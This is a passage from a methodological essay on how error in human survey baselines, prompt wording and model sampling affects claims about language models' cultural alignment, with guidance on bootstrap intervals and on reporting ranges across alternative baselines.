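The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with usable answers, and above 2 for 14. The highest value, 5.56, came from AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, on the question of whether abortion is justifiable. Changes in tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. By comparison, sampling error in a national survey with an effective sample size of 667 would move a country by about 0.09 units on Tao and colleagues' version of the map, and a bias of 0.1 standard deviations on both axes would move it by about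 0.24 units.

The signal, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers, so it doesn't include differences between countries or human sampling error. If all the models gave nearly the same liberal answer, the signal would be tiny and the ratio high, even though every model would be far from Jordan. A ratio above 1 therefore means a researcher can't reliably tell a model from the average model. A low ratio doesn't show that a model is accurate, either. GPT-4o-mini had a median ratio of zero, yet its position was 3.05 units from that of GPT-4o, a model from the same family.

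Some of the measured noise also depends on technical choices. Adding the two standard deviations gives the highest plausible total, which is too high if the two sources are independent. But Nguyen and Ahmad recorded no chance variation for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because its developer doesn't let users set the random seed, so that model's true ratios are probably higher than reported.

#### Reversing the answer options

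*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares the noise from how questions are presented with differences between countries. The researchers put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. If people's answers have a standard deviation of about 0.3 on that scale, sampling error in a national survey is about 0.012, and a bias of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.03. Reversing the options could therefore matter more than either the sampling error or the bias.

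Khan and colleagues found similar instability when models chose between job application letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before they chose, for instance, strongly changed their preference between long-term and short-term thinking. In another test, GPT-4o's ratings valued lives from 11 countries unequally on a four-point scale with no neutral option. On a five-point scale, it chose the neutral option every time.

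They also tested whether closeness on a few dimensions predicts closeness on the rest. They grouped 65 countries by all six of Hofstede's dimensions, and again by every smaller set of them. Groupings based on one or two dimensions agreed with the full grouping hardly better than chance. This was true of the published human scores as well as the models' answers, so the problem is partly the assumption that a few questions can show how close one culture is to another.

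In their last test, Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. With a standard role-play prompt, the average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With a prompt that software had optimised on half of the human answers, the ratio was 1.94. They conclude that people from other countries are a better guide to a country's views than the models are.

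The lower ratio is weaker evidence than it looks if each country's entry is an average while the model picks a single option, as seems likely. Suppose a country's answers on a four-point scale split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. Its average is 0.33 on the 0-to-1 scale, so a model that correctly picks the most common answer is off by 0.33. Two countries typically differ by about 0.16 if the standard deviation between them is 0.114. A model that always picked the most common answer could therefore have a ratio of about 2 on such questions, which is too low to explain a ratio of 6.14.

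#### Two measures that disagree

The choice of distance measure is another source of error. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 WVS questions to four small open models in English, German and Czech, with and without asking them to reason first. He generated the answers either by sampling, which picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, or by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word.

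He then compared the answers with those from six countries on three measures. The mean squared difference compares averages, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares whole distributions, as the Jensen-Shannon measure does, but it doesn't use a midpoint, so it becomes very large when an option that is common in one distribution is almost absent from the other. The self-correlation distance compares how answers go together, such as whether religious respondents also tend to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The model rows in the table show comparisons with the United States.

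| Comparison | Mean squared difference | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in two different countries | 0.009–0.069 | 0.07–0.44 | 0.64–0.95 |
| Mistral, reasoning, sampling | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| Mistral, reasoning, greedy | 0.188 | 1.95 | Not applicable |
| Llama 3, no reasoning, sampling | 0.073 | 2.99 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3, no reasoning, greedy | 0.098 | 1.71 | Not applicable |

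With sampling, Mistral's distance from Americans was 0.022, within the range of distances between Western countries in the top row (0.009 to 0.024). With greedy decoding, the same model was further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians. Survey error could not produce a change that large. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, a bias of 0.1 standard deviations away from the model on every question would raise the 0.022 only to about 0.032. But 0.032 is still outside the Western range, so the claim that Mistral is as close to Americans as a Western country is depends on an accurate survey.

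For Llama 3, sampling improved the mean squared difference but worsened the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so which method brings the model closer to people depends on the measure used. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.47 across all the tests, 0.28 for Llama 3 alone, and 0.83 for Mistral.

Mistral also had good averages, but its answers to different questions were far more strongly correlated than people's are. Some of that excess could be chance, because two unrelated questions will typically show a correlation of about 0.1 in 100 model runs but only about 0.03 in 1,500 interviews. Libovický found that even the mean squared difference needs about 100 runs to settle within 0.005 of its final value, and 0.005 is more than half the distance between Americans and Britons. Most earlier studies used between 1 and 10 runs.

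### Models that have seen the survey

So far, the model's errors have been unrelated to the survey's. That assumption fails if the model learned the published results during training. Suppose that it reproduces a share *k* of the survey's error *u*, so that its answer is *h* + *g* + *ku*, where *g* is its own error. Its distance from the survey figure is then

$$g - (1-k)\,u$$

A model that recalls the survey perfectly (*g* = 0, *k* = 1) has a distance of zero, so it scores better than a model that gives the country's true average, which has a squared distance of *u*². For instance, a model that had memorised the Armenian WVS file would match its implausible illiteracy rate of 21.8 percent exactly, while one that gave the real rate would differ from the survey's figure by about 20 points. Comparing the two models' scores no longer removes the survey error, because only one of them reproduces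 it.

Wightman and colleagues argue that models have very likely memorised the WVS's questions and results after decades of publication, and give this as one reason for using the ESS. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. ESS results are public too, so switching surveys reduces the risk of memorisation but doesn't remove it.

Direct tests have found little sign that models can recite survey results. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) named a survey, its wave and the question, then asked for the published figure and allowed "unknown" as an answer. In all 180 attempts, the model answered that it couldn't reliably recall the figure. Naming the source in an ordinary request for an estimate didn't make the answer more accurate. For people who had been victims of a crime, the survey figure was 3.9, and the estimate was 8.4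 without the source and 10.1 with it. According to the paper, this rules out the model looking up a stored table, but it could still be adjusting a vaguer memory of the results.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested whether 37 models could reproduce the wording of a Lithuanian questionnaire. Twenty-two never closely reproduced it, and the rate of close reproduction was almost uncorrelated with the models' scores (rank correlation −0.04). But the test did not measure whether models remembered the survey's results, and its findings may not carry over to the WVS, whose English questions are far more common online than Lithuanian ones.

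*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) used a Gallup survey of 125 countries to test whether models remember survey results or infer them. The survey asked people what share of their compatriots would give up some income to fight climate change, and four models estimated the answers for each country. The researchers gave the models facts about each country, including the share of people who said they would contribute themselves, and then swapped the country names. If the models were relying on remembered results, the wrong names should have made their estimates less accurate, but the average error changed by less than 1 percentage point.

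This is good evidence about prompts with that much information, but weaker evidence about the usual alignment test, which supplies only a country's name. Claude 3.5 Haiku was still off by just 7.6 points on average when given only the name, compared with 5.4 when it was also given people's own willingness to contribute. The name alone was therefore quite informative, whether the model drew on memory of this survey or general knowledge of the country.

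A cleaner approach is to use a survey conducted after the model was trained. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that it couldn't rule out leakage, because its model's training data ran to October 2023 and the survey was from 2022. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) avoided most of this problem by adding a survey on the 2025 German election, which took place after developers had released most of the models it tested. But a model may still have learned the results of earlier waves. If a biased question gets the same biased answers every time, a model that learned the old results will match the new ones too.

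The WVS studies suggest that models rarely reproduce the survey's tables from memory. In Wedgwood and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4's average distance from the human answers was still 0.27 with the best prompt, and Saha and colleagues found that the newest survey was the closest match in fewer than half of cases. Partial memory is harder to rule out, because prompts that named a country helped most on questions such as the importance of God, where the answers are among the most widely reported WVS results. But large differences in religiosity also appear in ordinary writing about countries, so a model could have learned them without seeing the survey.

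### Do models lean Western?

Studies in this area most often find that models' default answers are closest to those of rich Western countries. Survey error can't explain this pattern for countries that are far apart on the map. On Tao and colleagues' map, GPT-4o was 3.9 units further from Jordan than from Finland. Jordan's position would have to be wrong by 3.9 units for the two countries to be equally close to GPT-4o. That is about 40 times the typical sampling error and more than 15 times the effect of the 0.1 bias described above.

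Wightman and colleagues' results show a similar pattern in a different survey, the ESS, with a gap of 0.090 between Sweden and Bulgaria. For survey error to create the whole gap, Bulgarians' recorded answers would have to be 0.45 steps too far from the models' answers on a five-point scale, on average across all questions. A bias of 0.1 standard deviations is only about 0.1 steps. Nguyen and Ahmad replicated the pattern on the map with more varied models. All ten models they could place, including Chinese ones, were on the self-expression side.

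The size of the lean is less certain than its existence. If people in traditional societies overstate their piety to an interviewer, the survey places them too far from a secular model. This bias inflates the squared distance by a larger percentage when the true gap is smaller. A bias of 0.1 standard deviations raises the squared distance by 10 percent when the true gap is 2 standard deviations (from 4.00 to 4.41), and by 44 percent when the gap is 0.5 (from 0.25 to 0.36).

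"Western" can also describe a model's position on the map only loosely. Nguyen and Ahmad, who asked every question in English, placed GPT-4o-mini at (6.05, −1.72) and two of the Qwen models at vertical coordinates of 3.77 and 3.96, beyond the top of their chart. A model can be on the same side of the map as Sweden without resembling Swedes.

The narrower claim that models favour American values depends heavily on the language of the prompt. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) asked six models from Google and OpenAI to imagine a survey of ten people on a topic, with no country named, and correlated the share in favour of each position with the WVS and EVS results. In English, all six models matched the United States more closely than they matched other English-speaking countries. Five of the six matched American values more closely than local ones in Dutch, as did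 three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

The models' answers correlated with human answers at about 0.4 at best, while most pairs of the countries studied correlated with each other at 0.7 to 0.95. When two populations are this similar, a few biased questions could determine which one a model seems to match better. The evidence that models are closer to Swedes than to Jordanians is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are closer to Americans than to Danes.

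### Does one model beat another on a given country?

Survey sampling error is a minor threat to this claim because most of it cancels out, but the prompt is a larger one. The table compares the GPT-5.4 distances quoted earlier from Wedgwood and colleagues' test with those of the other three models, where a lower distance is better.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
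|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user comes from the country | 0.336 | 0.292 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| Answer as a person from the country | 0.313 | 0.291 | 0.309 | 0.297 |
| Predict such a person's answer | 0.270 | 0.293 | 0.291 | 0.283 |

Claude ranks first with the first two prompts and last with the third, while GPT-5.4 goes from last to first. With the third prompt, Gemini gave usable answers to 79.0 percent of the questions and GPT-5.4 to 96.7 percent, so part of the difference between their scores could come from which questions Gemini skipped.

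The order of two models can also reverse within a single country. Wedgwood and colleagues used the same Russian survey to measure how far each prompt moved GPT-5.4 and YandexGPT-5-Lite, a small Russian model, towards Russians' answers. When told to answer as a Russian, YandexGPT improved by 0.020 and GPT-5.4 by 0.012. When asked to predict a Russian's answer, YandexGPT improved by 0.010 and GPT-5.4 by 0.081.

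Even when the prompt is fixed, random variation in the models' answers can make a ranking less certain. Wightman and colleagues calculated confidence intervals first by redrawing only the respondents, and then by also redrawing the 20 answers each model had given to every question.

| Model | 95% interval, respondents only | 95% interval, respondents and model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745–0.746 | 0.742–0.757 |
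| Mistral Large | 0.707–0.709 | 0.704–0.712 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.702–0.703 | 0.696–0.710 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.608–0.609 | 0.594–0.650 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.581–0.582 | 0.569–0.591 |

When the intervals include only the variation among survey respondents, Mistral Large is clearly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. When they also include the variation in the models' own answers, the two models' intervals overlap and the difference is no longer convincing. Claude Opus 4.7 is ahead of the others in both cases. DeepSeek V4's interval becomes about 60 times wider when the models' variation is included, because its answers to many questions were split almost evenly between two options, and redrawing the answers often changed which option was more common.

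These intervals are based on 50,116 people from 30 countries. For one country with 1,300 respondents, the respondents-only interval would be about six times wider, though much of that uncertainty would again cancel when comparing two models. Neither interval includes survey bias. If a country's true average lies between two models' answers, a bias of 0.02 on the 0-to-1 score scale can change the difference between their scores by 0.04, which is more than the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large.

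## How should the error be reported?

A published alignment score should come with a description of the survey behind it, an interval for random error, and a separate range for errors that such an interval does not cover.

### Describing the baseline

AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) is a good template for the description. It sets out what members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research must disclose about a survey, including the sampling frame and any groups it misses, the mode and languages of the interviews, the dates, the number of interviews, whether the margin of error allows for the design effect, and how the organisers calculated the weights. An alignment study should also state which weight and which version of the data file it used, because scores computed on different releases may not match. The World Values Survey, for example, gave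 version 5.0 of its wave 7 file a new identifier because that version replaced an earlier release.

These details vary between countries in the same wave, so each country needs its own line. For Myanmar, it might read: "WVS wave 7, file version 5.0; early 2020; face to face; random-route sample of 1,200 in areas where about 91 percent of adults live; weighted by region, sex, and urban or rural residence."

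AAPOR allows researchers to report a measure of precision for a nonprobability sample only if they describe in detail the model and assumptions behind the measure. The everyday-norms study and Hofstede's IBM data both rely on such samples. An interval for either would describe how much the averages vary between similar groups of students or employees, but not how far those averages are from the general public's.

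Weighting can change an estimate by more than its margin of error. *Guide to Using Weights and Sample Design Indicators with ESS Data* (Kaminska, 2020) gives an example from Austria, where the share of respondents who never used the internet was 19.5 percent without weights and 16.6 percent with them. The weighted estimate's 95 percent interval, from 14.6 to 18.8, excludes the unweighted figure. One possible cause is that a survey that picks one person per address is twice as likely to select someone who lives alone as someone who lives with one other adult.

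### Resampling the respondents

A bootstrap that redraws individual respondents ignores the clusters in which most surveys select people. In *ESS Round 8 Sample Design Data File*, Lynn (2019) used several methods to calculate the standard error for a trust question answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Sample | Clustered? | No weights | Weights only | Weights, strata and clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
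| Austria | Yes | 0.052 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| Belgium | Yes | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.065 |
| Switzerland | No | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.054 |
| Estonia | No | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.046 |
| All 23 countries | Some | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.031 |

Redrawing individuals corresponds roughly to the "weights only" column. It works well in Switzerland and Estonia, but the Belgian interval would be about 17 percent too narrow. In the last row, the weights also adjust for population size and move the average itself from 5.27 to 4.86, a shift of 13 standard errors.

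*Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (2026) describes a better method, the rescaling bootstrap, which Rao and Wu introduced in 1988. It redraws whole clusters within each stratum (a part of the country that the organisers sampled separately). If a stratum has *a* clusters, the researcher draws *a* − 1 of them with replacement and gives each respondent the new weight

$$w^* = w \times \frac{a}{a-1} \times t$$

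where *w* is the original weight and *t* is the number of times the draw picked that respondent's cluster. In a stratum with five clusters, the researcher draws four. Respondents in a cluster that comes up twice have their weights multiplied by 2.5, those in a cluster that comes up once by 1.25, and those in the remaining clusters by zero. Drawing all five would make the variance a fifth too small, and in a stratum with only two clusters the same mistake would halve it.

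A stratum with only one cluster cannot be resampled, so the software package *weightflow* (2026) treats it as adding no variation and issues a warning. The package also repeats the whole weighting procedure on every resampled dataset, because the organisers estimated the adjustment for refusals from the same respondents, and it would change with the sample. Outside researchers can rarely do this, since they usually have only the finished weights.

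Some files don't identify the clusters. According to IHSN, the Egyptian file for wave 7 has cluster codes from 1 to 150 for its 1,200 respondents, but all 1,813 Australian respondents have the same code, −4, as do all 1,127 in Puerto Rico. Australia's survey was postal, so it may not have used clusters. If a survey did use clusters but its file doesn't identify them, the researcher can redraw individuals and then widen the interval to allow for an assumed correlation between neighbours' answers. It is more honest to report the intervals for both a low and a high correlation than to choose one. With eight interviews per place, as Egypt's codes suggest, the interval would have to be 16 percent wider for a correlation of 0.05 and 55 percent wider for a correlation of 0.2.

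### The joint bootstrap

Wightman and colleagues got the wider intervals quoted earlier by redrawing the models' answers as well as the respondents. They had 20 answers from each of ten models to each of 45 questions, and repeated these steps 5,000 times:

1. For each model and question, redraw the answers with replacement, refusals included, and take the most common one.
2. Drop any question for which a model now has no valid answer.
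3. Score every respondent against every model on the remaining questions.
4. Redraw the respondents with replacement.
5. Compute each model's overall score and the difference between that score and the score of each country or social group. Average these differences over the ten models.

The middle 95 percent of the results then form the interval. Between 41 and 45 questions remained each time.

Adding the models' variation widened the intervals and also shifted some average scores. GPT-5.2's fell from 0.591 to 0.583 and DeepSeek V4's rose from 0.608 to 0.621, both well outside their respondents-only intervals. One reason is that the scores use each model's most common answer, which can change from draw to draw. In 200 test draws, it never changed for 336 of the 450 combinations of model and question, but for DeepSeek V4 it changed at least once on 23 of the 45 questions. If a model's 20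 answers split 11 to 9, about a quarter of the draws reverse the majority and another sixth end in a tie. Each reversal moves the model's answer by at least one step, closer to some respondents and further from others, so its score can rise or fall. Using the average or the full distribution of a model's answers would avoid these jumps.

The differences between countries and between social groups hardly changed, because a new model answer often raises or lowers the scores of most groups together, and subtracting the model's overall score removes this shared change. Wightman and colleagues conclude that a model's specific score "does not carry much meaning", while the group differences are stable. But those differences are averaged over ten models, which smooths out each model's own variation, so a group difference for one model would be less certain.

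Their procedure redraws individuals rather than clusters and uses a single English wording for each question. A study of cultural alignment could adapt it by using the rescaling bootstrap in step 4 and redrawing prompt wordings before step 1. For example, a researcher could write ten wordings of a question, ask the model each one 20 times, and in every round redraw the wordings and then the answers to each wording drawn.

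This treats the ten wordings as a sample of reasonable ways to ask the same question. Scores from prompts that set different tasks, such as answering as a Jordanian and predicting a Jordanian's answer, should not be pooled. Wording may matter little in some designs. Daryani and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' finding that the answer distributions from original and altered prompts correlated above 0.96. But a correlation can be high even when the altered wording shifts all the answers.

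The number of repetitions needed depends on how inconsistent the model's answers are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with right-or-wrong answers. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. More repetitions can't cut it by more than two thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Libovický recommends dozens of repetitions for survey questions, and more than one distance measure. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, is a poor substitute for repetition because it can change the average score as well as the noise (Miller 2024).

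### Intervals for scores, differences and ranks

Most readers want to know whether one score is higher than another, and separate intervals answer that badly. If two models' scores have standard errors $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ and their errors correlate at *r*, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Suppose that both standard errors are 0.006, *r* is 0.8 and the scores differ by 0.010. The two intervals, each ±0.012, overlap heavily, but the margin for the difference is 0.007, so the difference is statistically significant. A bootstrap gives the margin for the difference automatically if the researcher subtracts the scores within each round and uses the same redrawn respondents and wordings for both models.

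Distances also need a correction, because sampling error makes them too large on average and the bootstrap adds the same error a second time. In the earlier example with an effective sample size of 54, the true squared distance was 0.090 and the expected result was 0.109. The bootstrap results would average about 0.127. Doubling the original result and subtracting the bootstrap average gives about 0.09, close to the true value. This correction is less reliable for the Jensen-Shannon distance of a nearly perfect model, because that distance involves a square root. Scores based on correlations need the noise ceiling instead.

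Error is even harder to report for ranks. If two models are truly tied, one will still come out ahead by chance, and the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the same data, tends to repeat that result. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) shows that this method understates the uncertainty. In its ranking of schools, a version that draws smaller samples gave intervals 58 percent longer on average, and the widest interval covered 81 percent of the possible ranks. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrapping ranks at all.

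*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) describes a safer method. It starts with an interval for the difference between every pair of scores, and makes the intervals wide enough that all of them contain the true differences at once 95 percent of the time. If two of ten models are clearly better than a given model and three are clearly worse, its rank is somewhere from 3 to 7. The software package *csranks* (2024) applies this idea to the 2018 mathematics scores from PISA, an international school test. The United Kingdom ranked 13th, but its true rank could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd.

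### Rescoring against another baseline

Every redrawn sample has the same translation, missing provinces and year of interviews, so a researcher has to replace the baseline and recompute the score to find out how much these matter. The replacement can be a second survey of the same country, an earlier wave, a different index, or only the questions with the best evidence of comparability. It helps to change one thing at a time, so if the second survey shares only 40 questions with the first, both scores should use those 40.

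The paper should report all the results, including the inconvenient ones. They form a range, but not a confidence interval, because nobody knows how likely the range is to contain the true value, and all the baselines may share an error.

Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether their result depended on how they prompted the models. They reran 30 of their 150 scenarios with two other prompts, one asking directly how appropriate the behaviour was and the other using a scale from 0 to 100. Their main finding, that the models understated the differences between societies, held in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. The size of the shortfall did change. In a smaller test with 16 societies, prompts in the local language reduced it by between 22 and 69 percent.

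When a country has only one survey, the researcher can still report how wrong the baseline would have to be to overturn the result. Replacing one baseline with another changes Liu and colleagues' score by at most the average distance between the two. So if a model scores 0.06 higher for one country than for another, the errors in the two countries' baselines would have to add up to at least 0.06 to remove the gap.

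### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented but realistic in size. A researcher puts 40 WVS questions to Models A and B without naming a country, using ten wordings of each question and collecting 20 answers to each wording. The researcher uses Liu and colleagues' score, on which 1 is a perfect match. Country X's survey has 1,200 face-to-face interviews from 2018, with cluster codes. Country Y's has 1,500 from 2020, in only one of the country's two main languages. It has no cluster codes, so the researcher widens its intervals for an assumed design effect.

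| Baseline | A, Country X | B, Country X | A, Country Y | B, Country Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest wave, 40 questions | 0.860 | 0.845 | 0.800 | 0.812 |
| Second survey, same questions | 0.848 | 0.851 | None | None |
| Previous wave, same questions | 0.855 | 0.846 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Latest wave, the 15 most comparable questions | 0.871 | 0.853 | 0.824 | 0.829 |

The next table breaks down the error in three results. The margins are for 95 percent intervals, and the combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squared margins above it.

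| | A's score for Country X | A minus B, Country X | A's score for Country X minus its score for Country Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result, latest wave | 0.860 | +0.015 | +0.060 |
| Respondents | ±0.005 | ±0.002 | ±0.008 |
| Repeated model answers | ±0.004 | ±0.006 | ±0.002 |
| Prompt wordings | ±0.010 | ±0.012 | ±0.008 |
| Combined margin | ±0.012 | ±0.014 | ±0.011 |
| 95% interval | 0.848 to 0.872 | +0.001 to +0.029 | +0.049 to +0.071 |
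| Range across baselines | 0.848 to 0.871 | −0.003 to +0.018 | +0.040 to +0.060 |

Whether Model A or Model B is closer to Country X depends on the baseline. Model A is closer going by the interval alone, but the second survey puts Model B slightly ahead. Model A scores higher for Country X than for Country Y on every baseline. To remove that gap, the errors in the two countries' surveys would have to total at least 0.060 per question on average. The two German surveys differed by 0.027 on happiness, and an error of that size in both countries would total 0.054. But Country Y's survey missed the speakers of a whole language, so its error could be larger.

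The paper could then report: "On 40 WVS questions, Model A's default answers were closer to those recorded in Country X than to those in Country Y, by 0.060 (95 percent interval 0.049 to 0.071) on the latest wave and by 0.040 to 0.060 across the alternative baselines. The data do not establish which model is closer to Country X."

### What existing guidance leaves out

Miller gives the most complete statistical advice for testing language models. He treats the questions as a random sample of all possible questions and recommends standard errors that account for related questions. In his examples, this made the standard error up to three times larger. The adjustment matters for value surveys because their questions come in blocks about religion, trust or sexual morality. These surveys are also too short to detect small differences reliably. By his formula, a test needs about 1,000 independent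 questions to reliably detect a difference of 0.03. With the same assumptions and 45 questions, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would be 0.14.

Alignment scores probably vary less between questions than right-or-wrong scores do, so the real limit should be lower. It is also debatable whether the questions are a sample at all. A researcher making a claim only about the ten items used for the Inglehart-Welzel map can treat them as fixed, but a claim about a country's values in general depends on which questions the survey asked. Eriksson and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the choice of questions by resampling whole behaviours, such as kissing in all ten situations, instead of single scenarios. Their finding that models understate cultural differences still held.

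Miller's formulas take the correct answers as given, so they have no term for error in the human baseline. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also leaves out this error, dividing the total noise into noise from the model's varying answers and noise from the choice of questions.

Other standards cover human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, asks for the number of human participants, how researchers recruited them, the conditions of their test, and any differences from the model's test. The last item would be useful here, since a respondent may answer aloud to a stranger while a model answers a written prompt in English. But the standard is about people who take the same test as the model, and it doesn't cover survey weights, excluded regions or outdated answers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) comes closer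 by including "explain ground-truth validity" in a checklist, but it doesn't give a method for doing so.

AAPOR's reporting rules cover surveys thoroughly but don't cover how AI researchers use them. Members must include a general statement acknowledging unmeasured error, but readers can't tell from it how large the error is. The 2026 revision also reserves the words "survey" and "poll" for data that come mainly from people. Under that rule, a paper shouldn't describe asking GPT-5.5 WVS questions as surveying the model.

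### The case for simpler reporting

Redrawing respondents takes only computing time, but varying the prompts can require many more model answers. Wightman and colleagues' design required 10,600 (ten models, 53 questions including alternative versions, and 20 repetitions). Using ten wordings of each question would raise that to 106,000, and asking them all in ten languages would raise it to more than a million. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling or the score is complicated. Weighted, clustered surveys often have complicated sampling, but a simple formula with an assumed design effect gives nearly the same interval for a national average. The formula is also the only option when the data file has no cluster codes.

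A more serious objection is that a combined interval can seem to cover more of the error than it does. In the worked example, the interval for the difference between the two models excluded zero, yet using the second survey reversed their order. Adding a term for survey bias wouldn't solve this, because we would have to guess its size for most countries outside Europe, and readers couldn't separate that guess from the measured quantities in a single interval. This is a good reason to report the range across baselines on a separate line.

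The effort put into reporting error can also depend on the claim. For a gap as large as the one between Finland and Jordan on the Inglehart-Welzel map, it is enough to report a line about each survey, weighted scores and one alternative baseline. A claim that one model beats another by 0.01 needs the full procedure. A researcher who can't carry it out can still publish the scores, rounded to two decimals and without a ranking.
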